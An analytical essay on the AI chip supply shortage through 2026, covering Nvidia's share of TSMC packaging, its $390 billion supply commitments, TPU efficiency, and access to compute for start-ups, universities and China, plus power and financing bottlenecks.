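Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains another way to estimate the shares, which is to multiply the number of accelerators a company sells by the materials in each one, then divide by the world's supply. If a company sold 1.6 million accelerators in a quarter and 16 fitted on a CoWoS wafer, it would have used 100,000 wafers. TSMC could package roughly 210,000 wafers a quarter in late 2025, so the company's share would be 48%. Epoch AI also shifts the demand about eight weeks earlier, because chips are packaged well before they are sold.

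Nvidia's share depends heavily on the estimate of total supply. Epoch AI puts TSMC's packaging capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while the bank Mizuho expected 140,000. If capacity grows steadily over the year, Nvidia's 595,000 wafers would be 58% of supply on Epoch AI's estimate and 47% on Mizuho's. Nvidia may also have obtained some of the extra capacity in Mizuho's estimate, so its share could still be near 60%.

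### What the $390 billion covers

Nvidia's supply commitments have grown much faster than its business. The table compares total commitments with Nvidia's direct costs, meaning what it spent on the products it sold that quarter. The October 2026 figure comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing.

| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Direct costs in the quarter | Quarters of costs covered |
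|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

The total covers parts and manufacturing capacity. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists the July figure separately from cloud services ($29 billion), Nvidia's own data-centre leases ($25 billion), investments in other companies ($25 billion) and buildings and equipment ($8 billion). The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus is also separate.

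Shilov gives a larger total of $540 billion for commitments to both suppliers and customers. In July the other categories, including $56 billion of support for AI clouds and future tenants, came to $143 billion. The additional $150 billion in October therefore probably falls into the same categories.

Nvidia's agreements run to the end of the decade, but as of July, $267 billion of the $279 billion was due by January 2029. The contracts Nvidia added between July and October may run longer.

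Most of the growth between April and July was for memory. Epoch AI estimates that the whole HBM market was worth $35 billion in 2025. If half of the $160 billion increase was for HBM, and Nvidia spread it over two and a half years, it would come to $32 billion a year, almost as much as every buyer together spent in 2025. (The other half could be ordinary memory, which Nvidia's racks also need.)

Some of that money goes toward higher memory prices rather than more memory. Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027, according to Manufacturing Dive. If the price of a part doubles, ordering the same number adds twice as much to the commitments.

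Nvidia's $390 billion of supplies looks more like a plan for very fast growth than a stockpile to keep parts from competitors. Its forecasts imply revenue of about $424 billion for the year to January 2027 and $741 billion for the year after. At a gross margin of 72.5%, direct costs in that second year would be about $204 billion, so the supplies would last less than two years at that rate. But Nvidia's intention to use all the memory it buys doesn't help a competitor that can't get any.

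### Can supplier contracts shut others out?

Some of Nvidia's contracts fund new factories. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of chip substrates, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and the additional capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes similar deals worth billions of dollars for packaging, testing and optical parts.

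Whether this hurts other buyers depends on what would have happened without Nvidia's money. Suppose a part has an annual output of 100 units, of which Nvidia buys 60:

| What Nvidia does | World output | Nvidia gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Pays for 50 new units and reserves them | 150 | 110 | 40 |
| Reserves 20 existing units | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Pays for 50 new units with tools that would have let others add 20 | 150 | 110 | 40 instead of 60 |

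In the second row, nobody loses supply, although the others' share falls from 40% to 27%. The third row shows plain exclusion. The fourth case is harder to detect because output rises and nobody's deliveries fall, but competitors grow less than they otherwise would have. This case is a realistic risk while chip-making tools and clean rooms are scarce.

Exclusion seems most likely in memory, because a contract signed in 2026 for delivery in 2027 mostly reserves output from factories that already exist or are nearly finished. It is less of a concern in substrates, at least in Kinsus's case, because Nvidia's money seems to be paying for new capacity.

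Nvidia's largest competitors can still get capacity because they can sign long contracts of their own. Amazon's share of 3-nanometre production has been rising, and Google and Broadcom have promised Anthropic several gigawatts of TPUs from 2027. A new chip company can't easily sign such contracts, even with a better design, because no supplier will build a factory based on its forecast.

### Do TPUs add to the world's supply?

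Ironwood needs the same scarce inputs as Nvidia's GPUs. In any one month, a TPU therefore mostly takes the place of an accelerator that someone else would have ordered. Over a year or two the supply grows, and TPU production can rise without a fall in GPU production. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 show how fast:

| Input | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers, worldwide | 0.79 million | 1.42 million | 79% |
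| 5-nanometre family wafers, worldwide | 1.70 million | 2.41 million | 41% |
| CoWoS wafers a month at year-end | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | about 87% |
| HBM sales | $18 billion | $35 billion | 94% |

Large TPU orders encourage some of this growth, since TSMC and the memory makers are more willing to add capacity when several rich customers want the output, but the extra supply takes years to arrive.

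A TPU could also help if it did more work with the same scarce parts. When memory is the tightest input, the useful comparison is performance per gigabyte of HBM. These figures use the makers' dense 8-bit speeds:

| Chip | PFLOP/s per 100 GB of HBM | Bandwidth per 100 GB of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 2.4 | 3.8 TB/s |
| GB200 | 2.7 | 4.3 TB/s |
| GB300 | 1.8 | 2.9 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin | 6.1 | 6.7 TB/s |

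With SemiAnalysis's training assumptions of 40% MFU for Ironwood and 30% for Nvidia, Ironwood gets about 1.8 times as much useful arithmetic from a gigabyte of HBM as GB300. Rubin gets 1.9 times as much as Ironwood. Moving memory from GB300s to Ironwoods would thus have increased the world's training capacity, while moving it from Rubins to Ironwoods would reduce it. (For serving models with very long texts, the amount of memory itself is valuable, so this measure is too harsh on GB300.)

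Google's newest TPUs apparently use TSMC's 2-nanometre node, while Nvidia's Rubin uses the 3-nanometre node, so they compete for packaging and memory but not for the same wafers.

Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes how many TPUs it makes, so a cut in output would be hard for outsiders to detect. The eighth-generation systems were still "coming soon" in November 2026, seven months after Google announced them. Tight packaging capacity or ordinary testing of a new chip could explain that. The most specific public account of a TPU delay gives power as the cause.

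### From hyperscalers to universities

Hyperscalers provide more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Amazon has its own Trainium chips but plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, according to the investment site INDmoney. Those GPUs would need 5.7 gigawatts, or about 2.9 kilowatts each. A company with its own accelerator and large GPU orders draws on TSMC's capacity through both its design partners and Nvidia.

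Factors other than a buyer's size also affect who gets chips. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius as the clouds with working Vera Rubin racks. Nvidia may have favoured CoreWeave and Nebius because it has invested in them, but the list is equally consistent with their sites and funding having been ready first.

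Nvidia's sales to neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses rose 195% from a year earlier, while sales to hyperscalers rose about 71%. So hyperscalers are not buying everything. But some of the neoclouds' customers are hyperscalers, as Nvidia acknowledges, and others are large AI laboratories, so a GPU in a neocloud's building may serve Microsoft or OpenAI.

Large laboratories that rent chips can't always get them when they want them. Kress told investors that these companies' growth was "limited by compute" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Her company sells compute and so has an interest in saying this, but Anthropic's expensive short-notice rentals in 2026 support her claim. Google's cut to free Gemini accounts that October may be another sign of the shortage.

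Smaller developers face higher rental prices because of the shortage. At the prices Nvidia described in November 2026, a fixed budget bought less than 63% of the B300 hours it had bought at the chip's launch, and as little as half as many Hopper hours after a contract renewal as before. Nvidia chose these examples to show that its chips keep their value, so average rental prices may have risen less.

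The length of the contract can be a bigger obstacle than the hourly price. A start-up that needs 256 GPUs for three months at $3 an hour each would pay about $1.7 million. If the cloud company requires a three-year reservation, the start-up has to commit to $20.2 million and hope that it can rent out the time it doesn't use. SiliconANGLE advises companies to secure capacity for several years and to agree in advance on a substitute, such as Blackwell if Rubin isn't available. That advice is sensible for a bank, but a start-up with money for 18 months can't follow it.

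Universities have far fewer chips than large technology companies. Princeton's AI research cluster, announced in 2024, had 300 H100s, and Amazon's order for 2027 and 2028 is more than 6,000 times as large. Google lends some researchers free TPUs through its TPU Research Cloud, which helps with experiments but not with training a leading model. Academics can still study open models that others have trained, but they can't easily check claims that depend on repeating the training.

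Relief is unlikely to come soon. Manufacturing Dive reports that Nvidia expects demand to exceed its supply at least until early 2028.

### China without TSMC

Chinese developers have money, engineers and electricity, but US rules largely cut them off from TSMC, the leading foundry. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's main designer of AI accelerators. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced accelerators and chip-making tools to China, and it later restricted sales of HBM too. ASML has never been able to ship EUV machines to China.

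The rules for Nvidia's older chips have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export the H20, a weaker GPU that Nvidia had designed for China. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case, with limits on volume, but still barred exports of Blackwell chips.

Few sales followed. In the quarter to July 2026, shipments of Hopper GPUs to China brought Nvidia less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027.

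The uncertainty also wasted some scarce manufacturing capacity for a time. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. Each had already used up wafers, packaging and HBM. If the rules let Nvidia sell its newest chips freely to China, buyers elsewhere would probably wait longer, since Nvidia can't meet demand even without China.

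Huawei depends on Chinese foundries with older tools. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across its whole Ascend range. A 910C contains two dies and has about 0.78 PFLOP/s of 16-bit speed, compared with 2.5 for a GB200. If every pair of dies performed like a 910C, all 1.6 million would equal about 250,000 GB200s. Amazon's order is for eight times as many GPUs, including some faster models.

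The largest sites differ even more. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Because China has plenty of energy, Epoch AI points to Huawei's much smaller chip output and the lower efficiency of its chips as explanations. China could spread its chips over more sites, so comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the countries.

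Chinese developers do get useful work from these chips. The AI company DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving that traffic is inference, which is easier than training to move to slower chips because an operator can divide separate requests among many machines. Using Huawei's chips for inference also frees DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs for training. Export controls have therefore limited China's total computing capacity more than they have limited what its developers can do with each chip.

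### Do power, buildings or money run out first?

Power could also be a bottleneck. There is evidence of finished data centers with power standing empty while their owners wait for chips, which suggests that chips are the scarcest input. But there is also evidence of chips piling up in storage, which suggests that power is scarcer.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that power and a lack of finished buildings were his biggest problem, and that chips might sit in storage because he couldn't plug them in. Patel and colleagues wrote in the same month that Google couldn't install TPUs as fast as it wanted, mainly because of power. They also blamed Google's paperwork, because each new data-centre supplier needs a master agreement and Google often took up to three years to sign one.

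Patel and colleagues cite no documents for the three years, and their firm sells data on data centres. But their claim is consistent with Google's decision to guarantee Fluidstack's rent at sites that bitcoin miners had already connected to the grid, which would be odd if Google could quickly lease enough buildings itself. The claim is about 2025, however, and is little help in judging whether TPUs were short of packaging or memory in late 2026.

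Sites are slow to prepare. SiliconANGLE quotes Huang as saying that land, power and building shells are "often two to three years out". New fabs take even longer to reach full output.

A company has good reason to secure buildings first, because idle chips cost far more than idle buildings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for a little over one gigawatt of Anthropic's TPUs, and $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, a gigawatt of TPUs costs up to $19 million a day. A gigawatt of buildings, spread over 15 years, costs about $2 million a day. A developer that expects a shortage of either should therefore prefer to have empty buildings than unused chips. When chips do sit idle for lack of power, the likely cause is a late grid connection, not an unwillingness to pay.

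Scarce power also changes which chip a buyer wants. SiliconANGLE puts Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt at about $18 billion with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. A company that can get only one gigawatt may accept the higher price if Rubin does enough extra work with the same electricity. This partly protects Nvidia from cheaper but less efficient accelerators.

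Of the possible bottlenecks, finance seems the least likely to hold back the strongest AI developers. Epoch AI counts nearly $50 billion of debt for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $4.5 billion of the TPU debt without any protection from Broadcom, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. The protected lenders are also repaid first, which explains part of the difference, so Broadcom's support is worth less than 2.75 points to them.

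Anthropic is an unusually favourable case because its revenue was growing faster than almost any company's in history and suppliers backed most of the borrowing. Nvidia writes that many AI clouds and model makers are growing faster than their credit can support. Nvidia has signed $20 billion of data-centre leases that it intends to pass on to other companies, so it now helps decide who gets powered buildings as well as GPUs. A small developer without such a backer can run out of credit long before TSMC's capacity limits it.
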